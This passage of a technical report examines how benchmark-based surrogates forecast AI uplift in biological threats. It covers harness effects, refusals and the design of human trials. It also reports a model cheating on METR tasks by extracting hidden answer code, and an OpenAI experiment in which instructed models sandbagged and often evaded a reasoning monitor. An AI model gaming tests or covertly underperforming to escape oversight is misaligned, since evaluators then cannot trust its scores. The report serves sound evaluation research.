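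Uplift forecasters therefore need to check how a new model was made, as well as how far it is from earlier ones on an index. If developers made it in much the same way as the models in past trials, forecasters can use a surrogate to fill in or modestly extend a known pattern. If developers used a new training method, forecasters using the surrogate are extrapolating, even if the new model's index score is no higher than before. A reasoning model and an older model with the same score might give a novice quite different help.

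Forecasts of the general trend were less affected. Ho and colleagues found that extending the line from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the index over the following year. Every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model. But small errors on the index can be large in practice. The index rose by about 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Extending the slower trend for one year would have given a forecast 0.34 units too low, which is equivalent to a time horizon about 3.5 times too short by Ho and colleagues' conversion.

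A builder could use the index to detect that progress has sped up, but not reliably. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but they also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when the pace had not changed. A change of method may also leave the index's pace unchanged, so the index would not reveal it.

A builder can look up when developers adopted new training methods and report a surrogate's errors separately for models from before and after the change. Pimpale and colleagues could not do this in their comparison of six methods because nearly all of their models came from before the change. A change in training methods can also make prediction intervals too narrow. An interval based on the judges' usual error in mathematics (0.42) would extend about 1.3 units either way, and all five reasoning models would have fallen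 outside it. Wider intervals would help, but the shift to reasoning models is the only change of this size in these tests, which is not enough to determine how wide they should be.

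## Why a new model's scores may not mean what earlier scores meant

A regression surrogate predicts the same uplift from a benchmark score of 60, whichever model got the score. A new training method can make that prediction wrong, but so can smaller changes to the benchmark, to how testers run it, or to which questions the model will answer. The uplift that goes with a given score can also change as people come to use AI differently.

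Some of these changes can push a forecast either up or down, and a forecaster can allow for the added error by widening the prediction interval. Others tend to make the forecast too low, which is more dangerous because a developer may then release a model that helps people more than anyone expected. A forecast that is too high may lead a developer to run an unnecessary trial.

To compare the sizes of these errors, suppose each extra point on a benchmark raises U by 3%. This figure is invented, and a real one would differ between benchmarks.

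### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows each game to the model and carries out its moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long games so that earlier work remained available. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

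| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. A surrogate that used this benchmark would forecast three times as large a U from a score of 99.9% as from 62.7%. The second harness also makes it harder to tell the six settings apart, because the benchmark is saturated at all of them. In the standard harness, their scores differ by up to 45 points.

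OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it also says that its own products use both features. If so, scores from the standard harness understate the performance its customers get.

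It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With both models in the same harness, Astra led by 55 points instead of 92.

A mismatch can also hide progress. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives Sol an average of 82% on ReproBAIT, which asks a model to rebuild published biology AI tools from their scientific papers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later reported SecureBio's results as 83% for Astra and 69% for Sol, with both models tested on the same six tasks. The two scores for Sol probably come from different selections of tasks. A forecaster who compared Sol's 82% with Astra's 83% would see a gain of one point, but the gain on the same tasks was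 14 points.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them. A builder should also run every model, old and new, in the set-up closest to the one trial participants used. Even then, a low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in an early test and 71% after other researchers gave it better tools.

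### Cheating on the test

When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

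| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

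The earlier forecast for Anthropic's virus protocol used a slope of 0.62 between the logarithms of time horizon and U. With that slope, using a time horizon of 71 hours instead of 11.3 would triple the forecast, and using 270 hours would multiply it by seven. The slope is unreliable, but these differences show how much a forecast can depend on the scoring rule.

For uplift in laboratory work, counting cheating as failure is probably the best of the three options, because a model helping a novice grow cells has no hidden answer to find. This scoring may still understate the ability of a model that cheated but could have solved the task properly. Hacking is different because finding an unintended way into a system is often the skill that matters.

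The proper fix is to close the loophole and rerun the task. Until then, a builder can put all three figures through the surrogate and report the range of forecasts. Testers should also keep their instructions the same across models, because METR believes that a task's wording affects how often models cheat.

### Flawed questions and leaked answers

Mistakes in a benchmark can hold scores down. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems and uses software tests to check each solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a specific function name that the problem didn't mention.

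That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%. A forecaster relying on a surrogate would mistake the slowdown near that limit for a slowdown in ability.

Leaked answers raise scores. The benchmark problems come from public software projects, and OpenAI found that models from three developers could reproduce the original human fix for some of them. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A new version could score higher because its training data contained more of the answers.

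OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to replace SWE-bench Verified. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Incomplete solutions can pass some of these tasks because their tests check too little.

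Benchmarks for dangerous skills have the same problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known flaws in a web browser component, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspects that this kind of recall inflated the score. It built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol on that version.

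New, private questions are the best protection against leaks, and repeated audits can find flawed questions. But a coefficient fitted to scores on the old questions may not apply to the new ones, so the builder has to test earlier models on the new questions and refit the surrogate.

### Saturated tests predict no further uplift

Once a benchmark can't register further progress, a surrogate built on it will forecast no further uplift, however much better the next model is. Biology knowledge tests may be close to this point. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 on four such tests, and it outscored essentially every expert who had taken them. (One expert did better on one test, but had answered only two of its questions.)

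SecureBio's later results for two OpenAI models show how much a forecast depends on the choice of test. The last column applies the invented weight of 3% per point:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in forecast U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare specialist knowledge | 67.6% | 61.6% | −16% |
| Human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% | −2% |
| Virology troubleshooting | about 54% | 57.8% | +12% |
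| Rebuilding biology AI tools (ReproBAIT) | 69% | 83% | +51% |

The April version of GPT-5.5 had already scored 64.7% on the test about human pathogens, so a surrogate using that test alone would have forecast almost the same uplift for three OpenAI models in a row. ReproBAIT, which requires the model to carry out a long piece of work, still showed a clear gain.

When a new model scores no higher than the last one, the benchmark may be saturated, or the new model may know no more about pathogens. A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench, its test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, may be approaching saturation, although Astra scored only 48% on it. The remaining questions could be very hard, or some of them could have faulty answer keys.

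When a test is saturated, the usual fix is a harder test, preferably one that involves doing a task. But scores on the new test can't be related to past trials until someone runs it on the models that participants used in those trials. This is worth doing early because developers withdraw old models. Until then, a forecaster can treat a score on the saturated test as a lower bound on the model's capability.

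### Refusals hide what a model knows

OpenAI tests its models on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting that matter for biological threats. Astra refused many of them, so its score depends on how the tester counts refusals:

| Refusals | Astra's score |
| --- | --- |
| Count as wrong | 63.3% |
| Left out | about 86% |
| Count as right | 90.0% |

OpenAI publishes the first and last figures. The middle one, 38 correct answers out of 44 attempted, follows from them if refused questions earned nothing. OpenAI's warning level for this test is 80%, the score experts would get by choosing their most common answer to each question. Astra is below that level on one of the three figures and above it on the other two. Under the 3% assumption, using the last figure instead of the first would more than double a forecast of U.

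None of these ways of counting refusals is ideal. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer because that gives an upper limit on the score. SecureBio leaves refusals out, but the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than the rest. Claude Opus 4's corrected score on the human pathogen test comes from less than 10% of the questions because the model refused the others. Refusals may also be incomplete. SecureBio found that the pre-release GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then provided much of the answer anyway.

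The safest fix is to benchmark a version of the model without safeguards, often called "helpful-only". For example, on a task about getting past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol set a new record, while the version prepared for launch refused the task.

Many uplift trials also use models without safeguards, so a builder who enters the public version's scores pairs one system's uplift with another's abilities. As refusals become more common, this mismatch will lower forecasts for new models. But a helpful-only version differs from the public model in more than its refusals. Astra's ordinary version scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations affect a human protein, while a helpful-only version scored 0.35.

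A forecaster therefore needs to know which version of the model was used in each test and how the tester counted refusals. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* was designed to make developers disclose how they run such tests.

### A model that does worse on purpose

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated Sol. This awareness could affect scores in several ways, but the greatest danger for a surrogate is sandbagging, in which the model deliberately performs below its ability.

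To test whether its models could underperform on purpose, OpenAI told them to do so. Their accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Under the 3% assumption, that 15.9-point drop would cut a forecast of U by 37%.

OpenAI also used a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the models were instructed to avoid detection, the monitor still caught Sol nearly every time, but it caught Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

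The experiment shows that a surprisingly low score is weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be. The models underperformed because OpenAI asked them to, so it doesn't show that either would do so without being asked.

Testers can check whether a model does unusually badly on dangerous subjects compared with similar harmless ones. They can also train it further on correct answers to bring out abilities it hasn't shown. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this training may work for skills people can demonstrate, but not for skills no human has, because nobody could supply the correct answers.

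### When a high score triggers oversight

Developers usually want high scores. When Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, it disclosed that it had trained the model on the public test questions of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 as well as the public training questions. It reported scores from a separate set of questions that it had not used in training. Without that set, nobody could have told how much of the score came from practice on the same questions.

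A surrogate could reverse this incentive. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that a high forecast should lead to a human trial, which could delay a release by months. The developer would then benefit from low scores on the benchmarks used in the forecast.

Publishing the equation would also show developers which score to lower. In the earlier example, with coefficients of 0.03 for a biology exam and 0.01 for an instruction-following test, losing one point on the exam reduces the forecast as much as losing three points on the other test. A developer could train its model to decline exam-style biology questions while still helping people who ask for the same information in ordinary conversation.

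There seems to be no public case of a developer doing this with a dangerous-capability test. But OpenAI already publishes "indicative thresholds" for its biology tests that could serve as targets. One is 54% on a set of open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, where Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. Nothing suggests that OpenAI tried to keep this score down.

Safety training could have a similar effect without any intention to deceive. Training that stops a model from helping people lowers both its score and its uplift, so a lower forecast would be correct. The forecast becomes too low only if the training affects the model's answers to test questions more than its answers in real conversations.

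An outside organisation could protect against this by keeping some of the surrogate's benchmarks secret and replacing them regularly. A large gap between a model's scores on the public and secret versions of a test would be a warning sign. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests. The list could state whether the developer had trained the model on anything resembling the surrogate's benchmarks.

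### When the model does the work itself

Most uplift trials so far have tested chatbots that advise a person. Newer systems can act as agents, carrying out a series of steps using software tools. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces a benchmark of three tasks for agents in biology, including writing code for a laboratory robot. Every model tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks.

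SecureBio also tried the robot task in a real laboratory in June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the instructions that controlled the robot, while a human assistant gave the model information about the equipment, photographs and any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This is a small sample, since a method that works half the time would succeed in all three attempts one time in eight. But in the Boston trial that same summer, DNA assembly was the stage where people with chatbots did no better than the control group.

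Here the person mainly passed information between the model and the machine, so their skill at questioning a chatbot and judging its answers mattered much less. A surrogate fitted to chatbot trials reflects how much of a model's ability was lost because users couldn't draw it out or apply it. If an agent removes most of that loss, the surrogate's forecast will be too low.

Suppose 20% of novices succeed unaided and 50% succeed with a chatbot, while the model alone succeeds 80% of the time. U is 50/20, or 2.5. An agent built on the same model could raise U to 80/20, or 4, if people let it do the task for them, even though the model's scores on knowledge tests would not change.

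Forecasters can add agent benchmarks and record which tools participants had in each trial. Until there are trials of agents, forecasts of their uplift are extrapolations, much like forecasts across the shift to reasoning models.

Agents also make time savings harder to measure. Some programmers in a recent METR study had trouble reporting how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent ran. A trial can deal with this by recording the hours a person spent on the task separately from the time until it was finished.

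### Control groups that already depend on AI

METR's early-2025 trial found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second study that August with over 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first. As before, programmers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for.

In its February update, METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger.

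The main problem was that more programmers refused to work without AI. Some would not join the study at all, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

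Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 26%, but a study would measure only 10% if the programmer kept those two tasks out of it. A surrogate fitted to results like this would forecast too little uplift even if its benchmark scores were perfectly accurate.

In trials of dangerous tasks, the organisers choose the tasks, so participants can't hold back the ones where AI helps most. They can still decline to join, leave when they learn they are in the control group, or use AI secretly. METR is considering fixed tasks for its own research, and shorter, more intensive studies with higher pay. Another option is to assign each person to use AI on either all tasks or none, but METR expects this would make people even less willing to take part.

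Control groups may also get AI help from their search engines without looking for it. Nobody appears to have measured how much this raises their scores in uplift trials, but even a modest increase would noticeably lower U. If 60% of people succeed with a model and 20% without it, U is 3. If AI answers in search results raise the control group's success rate to 30%, U falls to 2, although the model is as helpful as before.

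A surrogate fitted to older trials would then forecast a higher U than a new trial finds. One fitted to newer trials would understate how much AI as a whole has added to what people can do. Organisers can limit the problem by switching off AI features in the control group's search engine and recording which websites people use. A builder can also directly forecast the success rate of people using the model, then divide it by the success rate of a clearly described control group. A change in search engines then affects only the control group's rate, which researchers can measure again without testing the new model on anyone.

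## When a human trial is still needed

Benchmark forecasts are too unreliable to replace every human trial, so developers need a rule for choosing which models to test on people. They already have informal rules for this, and a surrogate could make those rules more precise.

### How developers decide now

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body of AI developers, describes three kinds of assessment:

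| Assessment | What it checks | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative | Whether the model scores lower than one that the developer already considers safe | Days |
| Bottleneck | Whether the model supplies a skill that experts think holds attackers back | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| Threat simulation | How much the model helps people carry out a safe version of a large part of an attack | No figure given, but trials have taken months |

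A relative assessment is often enough for a model weaker than an earlier one. It can also clear a model that is about as capable as an earlier one and will have the same safeguards. If a model outscores all its predecessors, a relative assessment may still be enough when the gain is modest and the model is far from any threshold of concern. Closer to a threshold, the developer may need a bottleneck assessment, which can clear the model if novices using it still do much worse than experts on key technical tasks. But novices with models from 2025 already beat experts on some biology questions, so this argument is getting harder to make. If neither assessment can clear the model, the remaining option is a threat simulation, a category that includes most uplift trials.

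The Frontier Model Forum calls human uplift studies extremely resource intensive and doubts that running one for every model would be feasible, or even informative. It suggests running them periodically to measure the general level of risk and applying the results to representative models. METR similarly suggests about two large trials a year.

Between trials, developers would rely on benchmarks, about which the Forum is more cautious than Vaccaro and colleagues. The Forum says nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world capability. It still considers an unusually large jump in scores informative, and some developers decide in advance how large a jump will lead to deeper testing.

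The two approaches are more alike than this suggests. The Forum would use results from threat simulations to decide what score on a bottleneck test should cause concern, which amounts to an informal surrogate based on one benchmark. It also advises worrying more about a modest gain when a model is close to a threshold, and a prediction interval can express that advice in numbers.

Developers' own policies leave more to judgement. OpenAI combines a growing set of automated tests with expert-led "deep dives". It needs the automated tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. In June 2025, when its models were approaching the "High" level for biology in its safety policy, OpenAI announced more testing and work with outside experts.

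A model can also reach a threshold for which an uplift trial is the wrong test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that after early signs that Astra might be at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, OpenAI ran further evaluations and concluded in September 2026 that it was. A model at this level needs no step-by-step human guidance to discover new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems. Testing the model alone measures that ability directly, whereas U measures how much a user gains. (OpenAI's rules may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on its way.)

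Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months, instead of one for each release. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy gives no number for "significantly", and neither requirement mentions a human trial. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

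Fixed rules have caused Anthropic trouble before. According to its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests (Anthropic, 2026). The old policy also called for a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for models that Anthropic might scale up before testing again. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and it used rough predictions in one area instead. A tested surrogate would be useful for setting this margin.

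Developers' testing has been uneven in 2026. Anthropic ran its virus-protocol trial on an early snapshot of Mythos Preview and relied on automated tests to cover the released version. The Frontier Model Forum says methods for applying trial results to a later version are not yet reliable, so developers make conservative assumptions about later changes. Anthropic reported no virus-protocol trial for Mythos 5, while Amazon tested its model both before and after adding safeguards.

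### Turning a forecast into a decision

Take a developer that considers U = 5 dangerous and has a surrogate whose forecasts have a standard error of 0.4 on the log scale (both numbers are illustrative). About two-thirds of the time, the true uplift will be within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast. The developer mostly cares about uplift being higher than forecast, so it can use a one-sided 95% upper bound:

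upper bound = forecast × e^(1.645 × 0.4) = forecast × 1.93

The true uplift should exceed this bound only one time in 20.

| Forecast U | Upper bound | Chance that U exceeds 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 3.9 | 1% |
| 2.5 | 4.8 | 4% |
| 3.0 | 5.8 | 10% |
| 4.0 | 7.7 | 29% |

If the developer accepts a 5% chance of missing a dangerous model, a trial is needed when the forecast is above about 2.6. Waiting until the forecast reaches the threshold of 5 would be a serious mistake, because the model would by then have a 50% chance of being over it.

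An error of 0.4 may be optimistic. The forecast for Opus 4.5 based on time horizons missed by 0.63 on this scale. The 0.4 is also uncertain if the builder estimated it from a handful of trials. The usual correction replaces 1.645 with a larger number from the t-distribution, which is 2.35 for a line fitted to five trials. This raises the upper bound for a forecast of 2.5 from 4.8 to 6.4 and lowers the cut-off from 2.6 to just under 2.

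### What a missed danger and a trial cost

There is nothing special about 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and a developer can build this into the cut-off. If p is the chance that uplift is over the threshold, L is the cost of missing it and C is the cost of a trial, a trial is worth running when:

p × L > C

In other words, p has to be greater than C/L. For the same surrogate, this gives:

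| Cost of a missed danger | Run a trial if p is above | Forecast cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times the cost of a trial | 10% | 3.0 |
| 20 times | 5% | 2.6 |
| 100 times | 1% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1.5 |

The Boston laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. A delayed release could cost a large developer far more than that, and a successful biological attack could cost society more than any figure in the table. At a ratio of 1,000, almost any model that helps people noticeably would need a trial, so the surrogate would save very little work. The last row is also the least trustworthy, because it depends on how often a forecast is badly wrong, and nobody can estimate the rate of one-in-a-thousand errors from a few trials.

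The developer pays for the trial and the delay, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed danger. If a tenth of that harm would fall on the developer, a ratio of 100 for society becomes 10 for the developer, and the developer's preferred cut-off rises from 2.0 to 3.0. This is a good reason for a regulator or another outside body to set the acceptable value of p.

The formula assumes that a trial always detects a dangerous model. If a trial detects one only half the time, p must be twice as high for the trial to be worth its cost. Small trials are therefore poor value despite their low cost, because they are more likely to miss a dangerous model.

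A developer also has a third option, which is to add safeguards without waiting for a trial. In this invented example, a trial costs $2 million, safeguards cost $10 million (mostly through refusals that annoy legitimate users), and a missed danger costs $100 million. The trial is perfectly accurate, and the developer adds the safeguards if it finds a problem. The table shows the expected cost of each choice in millions of dollars:

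| Forecast U | Chance that U exceeds 5 | Release as it is | Add safeguards | Run a trial first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 1% | **1** | 10 | 2.1 |
| 3.0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | **3** |
| 8.3 | 90% | 90 | **10** | 11 |

For a forecast of 8.3, adding safeguards immediately costs less than running a trial first, because the developer would almost certainly have to add them after the trial anyway. With these costs, a trial is the best choice for forecasts between about 2.2 and 7.

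A trial is useful only if its result could change what the developer does. Anthropic already plans to keep the stronger protections meant to stop Claude from helping people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, so another trial showing that Claude helps such people wouldn't change that plan. A trial could still help Anthropic decide whether to relax the protections, or whether Claude meets a higher threshold, such as being able to help a well-funded team develop a new weapon.

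### Models that need a trial whatever the forecast

The calculation works only if the new model resembles the ones used to build the surrogate. Some changes should lead to a human trial even when the forecast uplift is low.

A human trial is most clearly needed when a model is trained with a new method, because the relationship between a model's written work and its ability can shift, as it did when reasoning models arrived. The Frontier Model Forum says that extended reasoning or the ability to operate a computer may need its own assessment, even in a model that scores lower on traditional benchmarks.

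Some developers skip detailed assessments for models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, unless the models are specialised, for instance in biological sequences. This is sensible for small models, but a rule based on computing power alone would miss some important changes, because OpenAI can sometimes improve a model without a major new training run.

New tools and new kinds of input can also invalidate a forecast. A model that can watch a novice work at the bench may give much more help than one that only reads text, even if both score the same on a written exam. Gupta and colleagues cite guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that tests should mimic how people are expected to use a model. If people will use a new version as an agent with access to laboratory software, past trials of chatbots don't meet that standard.

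Not every new feature needs a trial. The Forum gives longer inputs and basic computer use as examples of features that may add little to what an attacker could already do. Someone who understands the threat has to judge whether a feature does add little, and should record that judgement before seeing the forecast.

Scores outside the range of past trials are a problem because forecasts get less certain as they move away from the data. For a straight line fitted to n trials, the standard error of a forecast is:

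error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the typical scatter of the trials around the line, x is the new model's score on a capability index, x̄ is the average score in past trials and xᵢ is the score in trial i. Suppose s is 0.4 and there have been five trials, of models that scored 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140:

| New model's index score | Error on the log scale | Forecast cut-off |
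| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 0.44 | 2.4 |
| 140 | 0.51 | 2.2 |
| 160 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 180 | 0.88 | 1.2 |

At a score of 180, almost any forecast would require a trial. The formula understates even these errors, because it assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. A builder could therefore require a trial for any model that scores more than a set margin above 140. The margin can't be zero, because most new flagship models outscore their predecessors and would then always need a trial.

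A surprisingly low score may come from a fault in the test or from a model underperforming on purpose, and the Forum recommends more testing in some of these cases. A developer should check the benchmark first, because that is much quicker than running a trial. If the developer can't find the cause, it has no reliable score to enter into the surrogate.

A change in safeguards can also call for a new trial. Gupta and colleagues recommend retesting after a developer responds to a material uplift result, and before it releases the model widely or expands its capabilities. Retesting is needed too if a developer loosens its filters, because a forecast based on trials with the old filters no longer applies.

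Trial results also become outdated as people find better prompts and tools for a model, so a result from launch may understate the uplift a few months later. The Forum mentions giving assessments an expiry date for this reason. A developer that has gone a year without a trial might run one even if no single update changed the model much, because small changes can add up to a large one.

A mandatory trial doesn't have to delay a release. The Forum notes that some developers add safeguards strong enough for the whole range of plausible results, limit access and continue testing. This approach suits threats that need many users or long preparation. It is less suitable for sudden and severe harm, which could happen before the trial ends.

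### Testing some models at random

Vaccaro and colleagues reserve trials for models with high forecasts and for "spot checks", but don't say how to choose the models to check. If developers tested only the models that worried them, they would never find the most dangerous kind of surrogate error, a low forecast for a model with high uplift.

Testing only worrying models can also distort the surrogate. For example, ten minor versions might have the same benchmark scores and a forecast U of 2. Suppose the true uplift is 1.8 for eight of them and 4 for the other two, which are unusually good at spotting a novice's mistakes. Expert testers notice this skill, so the developer runs trials on those two alone. When the builder refits the surrogate, it will forecast a U of about 4 for any model with those scores, although the average for the ten is 2.2. Developers would then run unnecessary trials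 on many later models.

A developer that wanted low forecasts could instead test only versions that seemed unhelpful. The refitted surrogate would then forecast 1.8, and the trial results would give no sign of the two dangerous versions.

Choosing models by their forecast alone is less harmful. If the true relationship is a straight line, a builder can still estimate it correctly from models with high forecasts. But the builder would have no results to show whether the line also holds for models with low forecasts.

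An outside body should pick some models by lottery for a human trial from those that would otherwise skip one. It should make the draw after the developer has submitted its benchmark scores, so that the developer can't prepare the chosen models differently. Government AI safety institutes could run the lottery. Vaccaro and colleagues already want them to keep secure registries of results and run shared forecasting models.

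A lottery with a one-in-five chance would have selected about two of Anthropic's eleven launches between February and October 2026. These trials could run after release, because the forecast uplift for the selected models is low. The developer would have to keep the exact model version available until the trial ended, along with any version without safeguards that the organisers planned to use.

When refitting the surrogate, the builder can weight each trial by one divided by the model's chance of selection, as is standard in surveys. A model that had a one-in-five chance then counts five times as much as one that was certain to get a trial, because it also represents four similar models that nobody tested. The weights make the results noisier, so a builder with very few trials should refit the surrogate with and without them and check whether the forecasts change much.

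Random checks often miss individual dangerous models. If two of 20 low-forecast models were over the threshold, testing four at random would find at least one of them only 37% of the time. The first few checks also provide little information about the overall failure rate. Even if ten random checks found no dangerous model, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The checks are more useful for measuring the size of the surrogate's errors. Each check lets the builder compare a forecast with a measured U, even when both are well below 5. If the measured values are repeatedly higher than the forecasts, the builder can correct the surrogate before it misses a dangerous model.

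### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, with a 5% false-alarm rate. For a task that people complete or fail, the approximate number needed in each group is:

n = 13 × [H(1 − H) + M(1 − M)] / (M − H)²

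H is the success rate in the control group and M is the success rate with the model. The chosen power and false-alarm rate give the 13, since (1.96 + 1.645)² ≈ 13. If 5% succeed unaided and U is 5, then M is 25% and n is about 77, or 154 people in all, which is almost exactly the size of the Boston trial.

However, this calculation applies only to testing whether the model helps at all. If U is really 5, a trial of this size will almost always show that U is above 1. A developer that wants to release a model has to show that U is below 5, which can take many more people. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly ask for equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within preset limits, instead of claims of "no significant difference".

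To rule out U = 5, the upper end of the confidence interval has to be below 5. This table gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for a 95% chance of success, using a one-sided 95% bound in the last two columns:

| Control group's success rate | To detect help if U is 5 | To rule out 5 if U is 1 | To rule out 5 if U is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 220 | 410 | 940 |
| 5% | 77 | 160 | 360 |
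| 10% | 28 | 76 | 170 |

The closer the true uplift is to the threshold, the harder it is to show that the uplift is below it. Trials of hard tasks also need far more participants than trials of easier ones, because so few people succeed. Smaller trials can sometimes still rule out a large uplift. The Boston trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably, but its upper limit of 2.62 for the core tasks rules out a fivefold increase on those tasks with those models.

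Recruiting 720 people for two groups of 360 would take a lot of work. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to their study at Amazon. More than 2,000 registered, and the study ended up with 527 usable participants across four areas. At that rate, getting 720 participants would take about 9,600 invitations. Each plan in the study also needed four to six expert ratings.

Tasks with graded scores need fewer people because a partial success still provides information. If the control group averages 0.3 of the available points, people with the model average 0.6, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.2, about 12 people per group are enough to detect the difference with 95% power. This helps explain how Anthropic could find significant differences with groups of around ten. But U can't reach 5 on such a task, so the developer has to set a lower threshold or define the threshold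 as a difference in points.

The decision rule affects power as much as the number of people does. To avoid false alarms, Gupta and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when a study makes many comparisons. With about 45 people using the model and 90 controls, roughly their numbers for each kind of weapon, a single uncorrected test has 95% power to detect a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. Correcting for a hypothetical 20 comparisons would lower the power to 72%. Their rule also required both kinds of uplift, which lowers power further.

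Vaccaro and colleagues prefer lenient corrections for this reason, and want researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results. The chemical plans in the Amazon trial show how the choice of correction could matter. The model gave significant help in revising the operational side of an existing plan but not the scientific side, and the chemical result did not count as material uplift. A strict rule is reasonable for a final verdict, but a result like this should count as a warning when deciding whether to test further.

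### What the result changes

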